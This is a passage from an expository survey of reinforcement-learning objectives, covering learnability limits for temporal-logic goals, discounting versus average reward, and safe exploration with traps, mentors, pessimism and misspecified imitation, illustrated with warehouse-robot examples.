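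*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) lets the designer write down the requirement itself. A formula combines statements about the current state with operators for time, such as F for "eventually" and G for "always". The robot's task becomes

F flag ∧ G ¬water,

or "eventually reach the flag, and never be on water". Operators can also be nested: F G up asks a pendulum to swing up at some point and then stay up forever. Each run either satisfies the formula or violates it, and a policy's score is the probability that its run satisfies it.

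Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if one can always tell within some fixed number of steps whether a run satisfies it. "Reach the flag within 15 steps" is therefore learnable, but "eventually reach the flag" is not, because a run that has not reached the flag after a million steps may still reach it later. "Never enter the hazard" is also not learnable, because a run that has been safe for a million steps may still enter the hazard.

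### Two buildings that look the same

The proof uses a pair of environments that differ only in a rare transition. For example, a robot is in a lobby with two buttons. In building 1, each press of the left button has a small probability p of taking the robot to its charging dock, and each press of the right button has the same probability of locking it in a storeroom. Otherwise nothing happens. In building 2, the buttons are swapped. The robot can never leave the dock or the storeroom, and the objective is to reach the dock eventually. The best policy is to press the correct button until the robot reaches the dock, which happens with probability 1, but the robot does not know which building it is in.

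1. Any policy presses buttons until one of them works. If that press was on the left, the robot reaches the dock in building 1 and the storeroom in building 2, and a press on the right does the reverse. The policy's chances of success in the two buildings therefore add up to 1, so for any ε below 1/2 it can be near-optimal in only one of them.
2. If no press worked during training, the data look the same in both buildings. Whatever the algorithm does with them, in at least one building its chance of returning a near-optimal policy is at most 1/2.
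3. After N presses, the chance that none has worked is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance of failure in that building is therefore at least (1 − p)ᴺ/2, which must not exceed δ. This gives

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

However many presses a designer allows, p could be so small that they aren't enough. If p is one in a million, the robot needs about 3 million presses for a 95 percent chance of seeing a button work at least once. The formula with δ = 0.05 gives 2.3 million, which is lower because a robot that hasn't seen a button work can still guess correctly half the time. If p is one in a billion, 3 million presses give the robot only a 0.3 percent chance of seeing a button work.

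A simulator that can restart from any state doesn't help, because the proof already allows the learner to try any action in any state. The argument also extends to every other formula whose truth can't be determined within a fixed number of steps. Each of these formulas has a pattern of behaviour that can repeat any number of times without determining whether the formula is true. Repeating the pattern forever makes the formula either true or false, but after any number of repetitions, some continuation gives the opposite result. Yang and colleagues build an environment in which waiting in the lobby repeats the pattern, one rare exit gives the same result as waiting forever, and the other gives the opposite result.

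When a fixed number of steps is enough to tell whether a run satisfies a formula, the problem can be converted into one that existing PAC algorithms can handle. Adding a record of the robot's progress to the state, and giving a reward of 1 when the run satisfies the formula, turns the task into maximising total reward over a fixed period. In the worst case, the size of this record is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

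Yang and colleagues also tested 15 existing algorithms, each combining one of five ways of turning formulas into rewards with one of three learning rules. They ran the algorithms on the pair of environments above, with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and on a grid that had trapping cells and in which moves often failed. In both tests, the number of samples an algorithm needed for a 90 percent chance of coming within 0.1 of the best policy depended strongly on the transition probabilities, and in the pair it rose steeply as p fell. The results show that an algorithm's success on one environment is a poor guide to how much training it needs on another, though they don't show that one-in-a-million transitions are common in practice.

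### Scores that the opening steps nearly settle

Discounted return is PAC-learnable even though a run never ends, because later steps hardly affect the score. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) turns this into a test that a designer can apply without any knowledge of the environment. An objective is *uniformly continuous* if, for every ε > 0, there is a number of steps H such that any two runs that agree on their first H steps have scores within ε of each other. Every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable.

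To see why, we can replace each run's score with the score of its first H steps followed by some fixed filler, choosing H so that no score changes by more than ε/3. The new objective depends on only H steps, so an existing algorithm can find a policy within ε/3 of the best for it. Changing back to the original objective can lower this policy's score by at most ε/3 and raise the best achievable score by at most ε/3, so the policy is within ε of the best.

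The table applies the test with a tolerance of 0.01. For the discounted return, rewards lie between 0 and 3 and γ = 0.9, so the returns of two runs that agree for the first H steps can differ by at most 30 × 0.9ᴴ.

| Objective | Steps that settle the score to within 0.01 |
|---|---|
| Reach the flag dry within 15 steps | 15 |
| Reach the flag dry before a random deadline, with a 1/15 chance of expiring at each step | 67 |
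| Discounted return | 76 |
| Reach the flag dry, with no deadline | No number is enough |
| Average reward per step over an endless run | No number is enough |

Average reward fails the check completely, because the first million steps don't affect the average over an endless run. A *reward machine*, which gives rewards that depend on earlier events, passes the check if those rewards are discounted. For example, it could reward a robot for reaching the goal only if the robot has not been through fire.

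The test can also be stated in terms of programs. An objective is PAC-learnable if a program can read a run step by step and compute its score to any requested accuracy. The program must stop to give its answer, so it reads only finitely many steps. If there are finitely many states and actions, a fixed number of steps is enough for every run at a given accuracy, and another program can calculate that number.

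An objective can fail the test and still be learnable. Yang and colleagues construct an example, though they know of none in earlier work. Even when an objective passes, learning it may be impractical. The proof treats every possible history as a separate state, and with 20 states and 4 actions there are more than 10²⁸ histories of 15 steps. Better algorithms exist for particular objectives, such as discounted return.

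### Discounting when no policy is best everywhere

Discounted return has a different defect in *continuing tasks*, where the agent acts indefinitely without being reset. According to Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, the usual definition of an optimal policy often doesn't determine which policy the agent should look for. It defines a policy as optimal if its return is at least as high as every other policy's *from every state*. Such a policy always exists if the agent can choose its action in each state separately. Large problems require *function approximation*, in which a neural network or other compact formula represents the policy, and the policies it can represent may not include the optimal one. The agent should then find the best policy it can represent, but there may be none that does at least as well as the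 others from every state.

For example, suppose a packing robot handles one parcel per step from a belt that endlessly alternates between ten sturdy parcels and ten fragile ones. Packing carefully earns a reward of 2 for any parcel. Packing fast earns 3 for a sturdy parcel and 0 for a fragile one, because it breaks. The robot's controller has a single speed setting, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

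| Policy | Return from the first sturdy parcel | Return from the first fragile parcel | Average per parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 22.2 | 7.8 | 1.5 |
| Always careful | 20 | 20 | 2 |

Neither fast packing nor careful packing is optimal by the usual definition, because fast packing does better from one state and careful packing from another. A controller that could adjust its speed to the type of parcel would do better than both from every state.

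The natural fix is to specify where the robot starts. The expected return J(π) averages over the starting states, which gives each policy a single number and restores a proper objective. But the start then has too much influence. If the belt begins with sturdy parcels, J ranks fast packing first, and the robot earns 0.5 less per parcel for as long as it runs. Naik and colleagues object that a long-lived agent may never see its starting state again.

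Naik and colleagues consider weighting each state by the share of time the policy spends there instead. The weighted return then equals the policy's average reward per step divided by 1 − γ, which is 15 for fast packing and 20 for careful packing. Because the factor 1/(1 − γ) is the same for every policy, the discount factor no longer affects how policies rank. They therefore recommend that the designer maximise the average reward directly.

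Raising γ can also correct the choice. In the example, careful packing is better from every state once γ exceeds 0.933. With batches of 100 parcels instead of ten, the threshold rises to 0.993. The threshold depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which the designer usually does not know. Many algorithms also become unstable as γ approaches 1.

Whether the start-state objective is a mistake depends on why the designer is discounting. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) distinguishes discounting that is part of the task from discounting that only makes the mathematics easier. If the packing robot has a 10 percent chance of being scrapped after each parcel, γ = 0.9 is its actual chance of surviving to the next one, and if it starts with sturdy parcels, it will earn more on average by packing fast.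 Naik and colleagues' objection is strongest when the designer chose 0.9 because it was the software's default.

### What the replacements give up

The table compares the alternatives using the two buildings, again with p set to one in a million. It shows how much a robot loses by always pressing the wrong button, and whether a PAC guarantee is possible.

| Objective | Loss from the wrong button | PAC guarantee |
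|---|---|---|
| Eventually reach the dock | 1 | No |
| Reach the dock within 1,000 steps | 0.001 | Yes |
| Discounted reward of 1 on arrival, γ = 0.9 | 0.00001 | Yes |
| Average reward, with 1 per step in the dock | 1 | No |
| Eventually reach the dock, given that no possible transition is rarer than one in a million | 1 | Yes |

Either a deadline or a discount makes the guarantee possible by making the rare transition unimportant. A robot that presses the wrong button forever still meets either objective to within a tolerance of 0.01. That is acceptable if nobody will wait a million steps for the robot to reach the dock, but not if it matters where the robot eventually ends up.

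Deadlines are a common choice. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) reports that many approaches use restricted, finite variants of LTL because properties of endless runs are hard to learn. A designer who knows how long the robot will be in service loses little by setting a deadline. However, a deadline that is too short may change the best behaviour, for instance by making it better for the robot to hurry along the water's edge.

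*Discounted surrogates* keep the formula but reward progress towards satisfying it, with one or more discount factors. The 2023 paper proves that a well-known surrogate of this kind is PAC-learnable for any fixed setting. When the discount factors are close enough to 1, but still below it, the surrogate's best policy is also the best policy for the formula. How close they must be depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so the designer cannot tell whether a given surrogate is close enough. Yang calls an objective *limit PAC-learnable* if a sequence of PAC-learnable objectives approximates it in this way. In the two buildings, γ must reach about 0.999999 before the correct button is worth 0.5. At that setting, it takes 4.6 million steps to determine a run's score to within 0.01.

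### Average reward in continuing tasks

Average reward has no discount factor to set, and it counts consequences however late they arrive, but it ignores anything temporary. On the floor where a fast step topples the warehouse robot one time in nine, a robot that always drives fast earns a total of 27 on average before it falls for good. A robot that falls on its first step earns 3, yet both have an average reward of 0 over an endless run. For such cases, Dewanto and Gallagher recommend a stricter criterion, *Blackwell optimality*, which requires a policy to be optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. This criterion ranks the robot that earns 27 above the one that earns 3.

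Discounting also has computational advantages over average reward. When an algorithm repeatedly updates its estimates of the value of each state, discounting ensures that each round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Without discounting, the basic version of this procedure may never converge. Discounting also makes estimates less noisy, though it adds some bias, and it works whatever the structure of the environment. Average-reward methods often have to assume that the robot cannot end up in separate regions with different long-run averages.

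*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) uses average reward to learn logical requirements in continuing tasks. *Omega-regular* requirements are those that a finite automaton can check on endless runs, and they include every LTL formula. The method covers a subclass called *absolute liveness*, requirements that no finite stretch of behaviour can violate. This subclass includes "keep returning to the charger" but not "never enter the hazard". The nearest substitute for the latter, "eventually stop entering the hazard", allows any finite number of entries, so it is useless if entering the hazard destroys the robot.

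The basic version of the method also requires a *communicating* environment, in which the robot can get from any state to any other. Even then, the automaton that tracks the requirement may reach a state it can never leave. Kazemi and colleagues design the tracking to prevent this, so the robot can learn in a single run without resets. Their method can also rank goals. For example, among the policies that keep returning to the charger, it can favor those that deliver as many parcels as possible.

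In experiments, the method reliably found optimal policies in continuing tasks where earlier methods failed. The theory guarantees that learning converges but does not bound how many steps this takes. It does not cover the two buildings, because the robot cannot leave the dock or the storeroom.

### Knowing how rare a transition can be

The remaining option is to keep the original objective and add knowledge about the environment. If the designer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000, about 3,000 presses without effect are strong evidence that a button does nothing. Reaching a goal state becomes PAC-learnable under such a bound. Other guarantees rely on a known *mixing time*, roughly how long a policy takes to settle into its long-run pattern. Someone who wrote a simulator may know these quantities, but the minimum probability is harder to know in a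 real warehouse because the rarest faults are likely to be unrecorded.

A learner that doesn't know the smallest transition probability can guess a lower bound for it. The algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) works in stages. In stage k, it assumes that every possible transition has probability at least 1/2ᵏ, and it sets both the tolerance and the failure probability to 1/2ᵏ. Once the assumption is true, that stage and every later one have a valid PAC guarantee. Once the tolerance is also smaller than the gap in value between the best policy and the next best, any policy within the tolerance is exactly optimal. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and from some stage on the algorithm returns only optimal policies.

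The learner can't tell when it has reached that stage. For an environment with five states, four actions and probabilities in whole tenths, the paper's worst-case formula allows a gap as small as 10⁻⁵⁵, which the tolerance would not reach until stage 183. Real problems can need far fewer stages. On nine standard benchmarks, policy quality settled at a median of stage 2. In one of them, the dining philosophers problem, a designer who stopped at stage 2 would have had an optimal policy but could not have proved it was optimal, because the computed upper and lower bounds on the chance of success began to converge only around stage 16.

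In 2019, Ashok and colleagues published another algorithm, which makes this uncertainty explicit by running for a set time and returning a policy together with the tolerance it can guarantee. If that tolerance is 1, it gives no information about a probability, but the designer at least learns that more experience or more knowledge of the environment is needed. Both algorithms learn from repeated runs that start afresh, so a failed run only wastes time, but a robot with only one run cannot try again if it falls and can't get up.

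## Choosing a target where mistakes cannot be undone

Suppose the warehouse robot stands in a hall with two doors. One leads to a room where it earns a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to a trap where it earns 0. Each door locks behind the robot, and the robot cannot tell the doors apart before choosing. If it could restart, it would only need to try each door once. With a single run, no learner can do well both when the left door is the good one and when the right door is.

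The reason is the same as for the two buildings in the previous section. If the run lasts T steps and the hall gives no reward, a robot that picks the left door with probability q has an expected regret of qT in one world and (1 − q)T in the other, so one of the two is at least T/2. Waiting does not help, because a robot that never opens a door has a regret of T in both worlds.

Theorists usually count a learner as successful if its regret is *sublinear*, meaning that regret per step tends to zero as the run gets longer. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a similar pair of worlds to show that traps make sublinear regret impossible without further assumptions. Most theory avoids the problem by assuming that there are no traps or that the agent restarts after each episode. Algorithms built for restarts keep exploring at random and eventually enter every trap they encounter,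 which is acceptable in a simulator but not in surgery or on a spacecraft.

### Optimal from wherever the agent is

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, proposed a standard that does not mention the past. Let V*(hₜ) be the best discounted reward available after the history hₜ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let V^π(hₜ) be what the agent's own policy π will earn from there. The agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* for a class of environments if, in each of them,

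V*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ) → 0 as t grows.

It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time tends to zero. The weak version allows infinitely many serious mistakes, as long as the fraction of time steps on which they occur tends to zero.

A robot that chooses its door by tossing a coin meets even the strong standard in both worlds. If it enters the trap, it earns 0, which is the most it can earn from there, so the gap is zero. Its expected regret is still T/2. Lattimore and Hutter point out the oddity that an agent that walks into a "hell" it cannot leave counts as optimal, but they consider this unavoidable for learning in environments with traps.

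### When mistakes are recoverable

Asymptotic optimality does lead to sublinear regret if the agent can recover from its mistakes. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) calls an environment *recoverable* if an agent can follow even the worst policy for t steps, then switch to the best one, with a loss of value that tends to zero as t grows. In such an environment, an agent whose expected gap tends to zero has sublinear regret, provided that the discount weights are positive and decreasing and the agent's effective horizon, roughly how far ahead it looks, grows more slowly than its age.

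An environment can fail to be recoverable under this definition even if no mistake is permanent. Suppose the robot can always walk back to its station in ten steps, and receives a reward of 1 per step at the station and 0 on the way. With γ = 0.9, the next ten steps always account for 65 percent of the remaining value, so a detour loses as much late in the run as it did early on, and the environment is not recoverable. If the weight on step t is e^(−√t)/√t instead, the robot gives relatively more weight to the distant future as time passes. At step one million, losing ten steps of reward reduces the remaining value by only 0.5 percent.

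*Thompson sampling* is one method that meets the conditions. The agent draws a possible world at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that world for about one effective horizon, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues prove that its regret is sublinear in recoverable environments but give no rate. They also warn that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in its environment, because any of them might hide a large reward.

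### Why an agent that must try everything destroys itself

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a version of this warning in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment (one whose probabilities a program could calculate), then with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible once the agent stops meeting recognisable situations in which it could cause the event with at least some fixed probability. The theorem relies on the *No Heaven* assumption, which says that no course of action in the agent's actual environment brings near-maximal reward forever.

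If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or *incapacitated*, the paper's term for being unable to destroy itself even if it tried. For example, suppose the robot passes an open stairwell every day and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrecked each time it drives in.

1. Suppose the robot drives in n times and then never again.
2. Imagine a world that matches the real one until drive n + 1, after which every reward is the maximum. A program could calculate this world too, so the robot must be asymptotically optimal there.
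3. The robot never makes that drive, so it behaves identically in both worlds. In the imagined one it passes up a value of 1 every day, while the No Heaven assumption keeps its own value below 1. The gap never closes, which contradicts asymptotic optimality.
4. The robot must therefore keep driving in. Its chance of surviving 10,000 drives is 0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, and this chance tends to zero.

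A similar theorem holds for weakly optimal agents, if the dangerous situation recurs on a fixed share of steps.

The No Heaven assumption is fairly mild. It allows the maximum reward to occur infinitely often, as long as lower rewards remain a non-negligible share of the total. It fails in the good room behind the door if 1 is the largest possible reward, because a robot there has nothing to gain from exploring. If the room gave a reward of 0.9, the assumption would hold. A designer could avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving the agent maximal rewards forever, but Cohen and colleagues note that this basically amounts to freezing the agent's policy. It would not work for the three best-known asymptotically optimal agents, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, because they try everything even if a heaven exists.

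The requirement to be optimal in *every* computable environment is more questionable. Step 2 relies on a world where driving into a stairwell once more brings permanent bliss. The proof does not apply if the designer can rule out such worlds beforehand, although even two plausible worlds can be too many, as in the two-door example. Incapacitation may also be harmless. For example, a railing across the stairwell makes that accident inaccessible without any loss to the robot. The theorem does not specify when the destruction happens, so it may come long after the robot's working life.

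An agent without the guarantee can stop exploring. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 but may switch permanently to 1 at some unknown step. With γ = 0.9 and the paper's choice of initial beliefs, trying the uncertain action at the start is worth 0.59, compared with 0.5 for the safe one. If the uncertain action still gives 0 at step 100, the chance that it will ever give 1 is below 1 percent and trying it again is worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying it. This seems reasonable, but it depends on the initial beliefs. Leike and colleagues recall an earlier result that bad enough beliefs can keep such an agent following an arbitrarily bad policy, provided that policy yields some reward.

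### Letting a mentor explore

A more modest target is to do at least as well as a *mentor*, a person or trusted program that can choose actions for the agent. A mentor who knows the building solves the problem of the two doors in one step.

Kosoy proves a strong guarantee of this kind for a limited setting. The agent has a finite list of possible worlds, each with finitely many states, and removes worlds that become too improbable. The mentor never enters a trap and takes the best long-run action with at least some fixed probability. The agent repeatedly draws a world from its beliefs and follows the best policy for that world, but it takes an action itself only if, in every world still on the list, the mentor might take that action. Otherwise it lets the mentor act.

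Kosoy measures regret against the best policy followed from the start, so the full loss from falling into a trap counts. If the horizon 1/(1 − γ) grows 16-fold, the bound on total regret grows eightfold and the typical number of requests for help only doubles. The agent has to know the horizon in advance, and the bounds get worse as the list of possible worlds gets longer.

Cohen and colleagues' agent, *Mentee*, works without a finite list and explores only by handing control to the mentor. It calculates how much it expects its beliefs about the environment and the mentor to change if the mentor acts for the next few steps. The larger the expected change, the more likely it is to hand over control. Its initial beliefs leave only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of handing over tends to zero. By then, Mentee can predict how much reward the mentor's policy would get, and it changes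 its behaviour if its own policy gets less. With ordinary discounting, its long-run value is at least the mentor's.

In the experiments, Mentee ran on a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20 percent chance of holding a trap, which gave a penalty of 30 per step forever. The mentor avoided traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than this mentor and all three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7 percent of steps.

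However, the guarantee has the same gap as asymptotic optimality. It compares Mentee with the mentor starting from the position Mentee has reached, so Mentee can meet the guarantee even in a trap, where the mentor would do no better. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only the exploration is safe, and that Mentee may still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it generalises badly from what it has seen.

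*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) sets a stricter target, which requires the agent to survive as reliably as the mentor. Sublinear regret is not enough for this, because the chance of avoiding catastrophe over a whole run is the product of the chances at each step. For example, an added risk of 1/√T at each of T steps totals √T, which is sublinear. But when T = 10,000, that is a 1 percent risk at every step, and the agent has practically no chance of surviving. The total added risk must tend to zero as T grows. The paper's agent acts alone only in states that resemble ones where it has already asked for help.

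### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make the agent's own choices cautious as well as its exploration. Their agent selects the most probable worlds, in order, until their combined probability exceeds β. It then applies the max-min rule, choosing the policy whose lowest value across these worlds is highest.

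Suppose the hall now gives a reward of 0.4 per step, and the robot is 97 percent sure that the left door is the good one. A robot that maximises expected value opens it, since 0.97 is more than 0.4. A pessimistic robot with β = 0.95 also opens it, because the more likely world alone has more than 95 percent of the probability. With β = 0.99, the robot must consider both worlds. Each door is worth 0 in one of them, so the robot stays in the hall.

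The agent may still ask the mentor. At each step, it samples a world and a mentor policy from its beliefs. It asks the mentor whenever that policy would earn more in that world than the agent's own worst-case value plus a random positive amount. It also asks whenever its worst-case value is 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of asking tends to zero and that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's.

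Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. The probability that the agent ever causes a given event for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − β) / (c·w),

where w is the initial probability of the true world. The constant c compares this with a *doomed twin*, a world identical to the true one except that all rewards are 0 once the event has happened. Until then, both worlds predict the same observations, so the twin always remains exactly c times as probable as the truth. If β is high enough, the twin is always among the worlds the agent considers. Causing the event then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. The designer does not have to describe the event or even think of it, although a program within the agent's limits on time and memory must be able to detect it.

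The safety guaranteed by a given pessimism setting β depends on w and c. If w = 0.1 and c = 0.001, then β = 0.95 gives a bound of 500, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. With the same w and c, a bound of 1 percent requires β = 0.999999. Letting the mentor act for a while first can raise w but not c, because the observations never favour either twin. A high β also discourages useful new actions, such as the first use of a better route, because they are as unprecedented as the first fire. Once the mentor has done something, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent is unlikely to repeat it.

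Cohen and Hutter ran no experiments, because the agent's calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of worlds. They analysed a toy case in which choosing heads gives a reward of 1, choosing tails gives 0.5, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. For every level of pessimism β, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. It can therefore outperform its mentor, but it also remains distinguishable from the mentor even when it is extremely pessimistic.

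Pessimism may also help when an agent is penalised for departing from a reference policy. If the reference is a learned imitation of a trusted person, an optimiser can choose strange actions that the imitation is too uncertain to rule out. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proposes a pessimistic imitation instead, which rules out actions that the person *might* never take and sometimes selects no action.

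### Poor mentors and absent ones

A mentor's performance may be too low to be a useful target. If the mentor has never dared to open a door, an agent that stays in the hall matches the mentor but gives up 0.6 per step. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that their agent should outperform people, because people often overlook patterns that their own observations make 99 percent certain. For general environments, they know of no proven standard that is stronger than matching a mentor but weaker than asymptotic optimality. Kosoy's agent gets closer to the optimum only because its mentor sometimes takes the best action.

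Using several mentors reduces dependence on any one of them. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) normally maximises expected reward. It also follows randomly chosen mentors, less and less often over time, and yields to a mentor whenever its own expected value falls too low. The aim is to perform well without doing anything that all the mentors would avoid.

Sometimes there is no mentor, or asking one is impractical. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studies an agent that can abstain when a situation looks unfamiliar. Abstaining requires a safe way to do nothing, such as stopping and waiting, which is usually possible for a warehouse robot but not for a car in the fast lane.

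### Planners that predict only the average outcome

A cautious rule does not help if the agent's predictions leave out the disaster. Many robots plan with a *latent world model*, a neural network that turns each camera image into a short list of numbers and predicts how actions will change those numbers. Designers often train these models to minimise squared error. When an action has several possible outcomes, the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average.

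*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that can reach its goal by crossing ice or taking a detour. Crossing takes 10 steps, but half the time the agent falls through and is stuck until the episode ends at step 50. Crossing therefore takes 30 steps on average, compared with 20 for the detour. The model predicts that the agent will end up at a point between the far bank and the hole, so the predictions used for planning never include a fall.

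They prove that no planner can fix this if it has only average predictions of the environment's dynamics. Imagine a second world where the crossing is safe and passes through a real state exactly at that midpoint. The average prediction is the same in both worlds, so the planner chooses the same route. Crossing wastes 10 steps in the dangerous world, and the detour wastes 10 in the safe one. As with the two doors, the losses in the two worlds add up to a fixed amount that better search cannot reduce. Unlike in the two-door example, the recordings here contain evidence of the danger, but averaging removes it from the model's predictions.

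The CoLaP planner keeps the world model but samples eight possible futures for each plan and scores them with a learned estimate of the time needed to reach the goal. This estimate is asymmetric. Falling through the ice takes one step, but the recordings contain no examples of an agent climbing out, so training pushes the estimated time for climbing out to a large value. Plans can also branch, so the agent can change its route depending on what it observes. The table gives average success rates on four tasks where the main difficulty was avoiding an irreversible accident.

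| Futures per plan | Score | Branching | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Distance to goal | No | 55.4% |
| Eight | Distance to goal | No | 61.9% |
| One | Learned time to goal | No | 67.9% |
| Eight | Learned time to goal | No | 88.9% |
| Eight | Learned time to goal | Yes | 91.4% |

Predicting the fall helps little if a fallen agent near the goal still gets a good score. Extra computation did not close the gap with CoLaP either. A planner with one predicted future and at least 20 times as many candidate plans remained 12 to 26 points behind on each task.

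Across all nine tasks, CoLaP succeeded 66.8 percent of the time, compared with 45.4 percent for the world model's original planner. It did poorly at handling objects. When it had to push a block past a pit, it succeeded 13.5 percent of the time, while the original planner pushed straight across and succeeded 37.5 percent. CoLaP looked only five steps ahead and rarely completed the safe route. It learns about accidents from recordings that contain them, so it does not solve the problem of a robot that must discover a trap by itself.

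CoLaP's target also counts a fall only as lost time. In the ice example, a fall loses 40 steps, so crossing is better than the detour whenever the chance of falling is below 25 percent. If the designer instead counted a fall as losing 10,000 steps of future service, crossing would be better only if that chance were below about 1 in 1,000.

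## Imitating an expert the learner cannot match

Many learners cannot act as well as the expert they imitate, so they cannot aim for its level of performance. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons. A humanoid robot has different limbs from a person, and even two robots of the same model differ through wear and small manufacturing faults. A self-driving car may miss hand gestures that a human driver would notice. A learner may also have a smaller neural network than the expert, as when a small language model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

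In *misspecified imitation*, no policy available to the learner reproduces the expert everywhere. Neither more demonstrations nor more computation removes the resulting error.

Suppose a warehouse robot earns 1 for each step it spends at a packing station during a 100-step shift, without discounting. The expert reaches the station in 10 steps along a narrow walkway above a pit, for a return of 90. The robot's camera is too coarse for such precise steering, so on each walkway step it has a 5 percent chance of falling into the pit, where it stays until the shift ends. It gets across with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, for an average return of about 54. A longer route over wide floor takes 30 steps and returns 70, so the robot's best policy is to take that route, even though the expert never demonstrated it.

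### Why copying actions fails

The simplest form of imitation, *behaviour cloning*, trains the learner to predict the expert's action in each state the expert visited. On the walkway, the robot errs on 5 percent of 10 steps, or 0.5 percent of the expert's 100 steps. A robot that takes the longer route differs from the expert at the fork every time, which is 1 percent of the expert's steps. Behaviour cloning therefore selects the walkway, however many demonstrations it has.

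The error rate is misleading because one mistake can affect the rest of the run. A robot that drifts off the expert's line may end up facing a shelf. No demonstration covers that position, so its next action is a guess that may take it further away. These are *compounding errors*. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound. If the learner errs on a share ε of the expert's steps, and each step costs at most 1, then over T steps

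extra cost ≤ T²ε.

The chance of leaving the expert's path at some point is at most Tε, and leaving it adds at most T to the loss, so the expected loss is at most T²ε. For the walkway, this bound is 100² × 0.005 = 50, and the actual loss is 36. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, the bound is 10 for a run of 100 steps and 250 for a run of 500 steps.

When the learner can represent the expert's policy, the error need not grow quadratically. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that copying with a logarithmic loss can achieve linear growth if the expert is also deterministic and the learner uses the same rule at every step. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that when the learner cannot represent the expert's policy, an efficient method is unlikely, in the worst case, to avoid multiplying the misspecification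 error by about the horizon. In continuous control, errors can grow exponentially, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a proof that changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent this.

Another remedy is DAgger, Ross and colleagues' algorithm, which lets the learner act, asks the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches, adds the answers to the data and retrains. The bound becomes uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the learner's own states and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert could recover from any mistake in three steps, u would be 3, and an error rate of 0.5 percent would add at most 1.5 to the loss over 100 steps. But even the expert could not recover from a fall into the pit, so u is 90 and the bound is 45.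 DAgger would not find the longer route either, because at the fork the expert would still recommend the walkway, which is the right choice for someone who can steer.

### Imitation as a game

Inverse reinforcement learning can avoid this problem because it compares whole runs. Earlier sections used it to find out what a demonstrator wants. Here the learned reward is only a means of training the policy. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, describe imitation as a game in which one player chooses a policy π and the other chooses a reward r that tells the learner from the expert as clearly as possible:

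min over π of max over r of [J(π_E, r) − J(π, r)].

J(π, r) is the return of policy π under reward r, and π_E is the expert's policy. Most methods alternate between two steps:

1. Adjust the reward so that the expert's runs score higher than the learner's.
2. Train the policy to do well under that reward.

If the true reward is among those the second player can choose, the learner's true shortfall is at most the maximum in the formula. When the learner can match the expert, the smallest maximum it can achieve is 0. In misspecified imitation, this minimum is usually positive, and the policy that achieves it is the replacement target, the best policy the learner can play.

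If the reward is 1 per step at the station, the robot's shortfall is 36 on the walkway and 20 on the longer route. If the second player can choose any reward between 0 and 1 for each place, the largest shortfalls are 38 and 30. The longer route has the smaller shortfall in both cases. But if the only possible reward were 1 per step on the walkway, the shortfalls would be 2 and 10, and the robot would take the walkway. The designer must therefore choose a class of rewards that includes the purpose of the task and leaves out incidental features of how the expert does it.

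This game's measure includes all the time spent in the pit, so an average shortfall of ε per step adds up to only εT. On the walkway, the shortfall is 0.36 per step, which shows the problem much more clearly than an error rate of 0.005. To measure the shortfall, the learner has to act in the environment and see where its mistakes lead.

### Searching everywhere or near the expert

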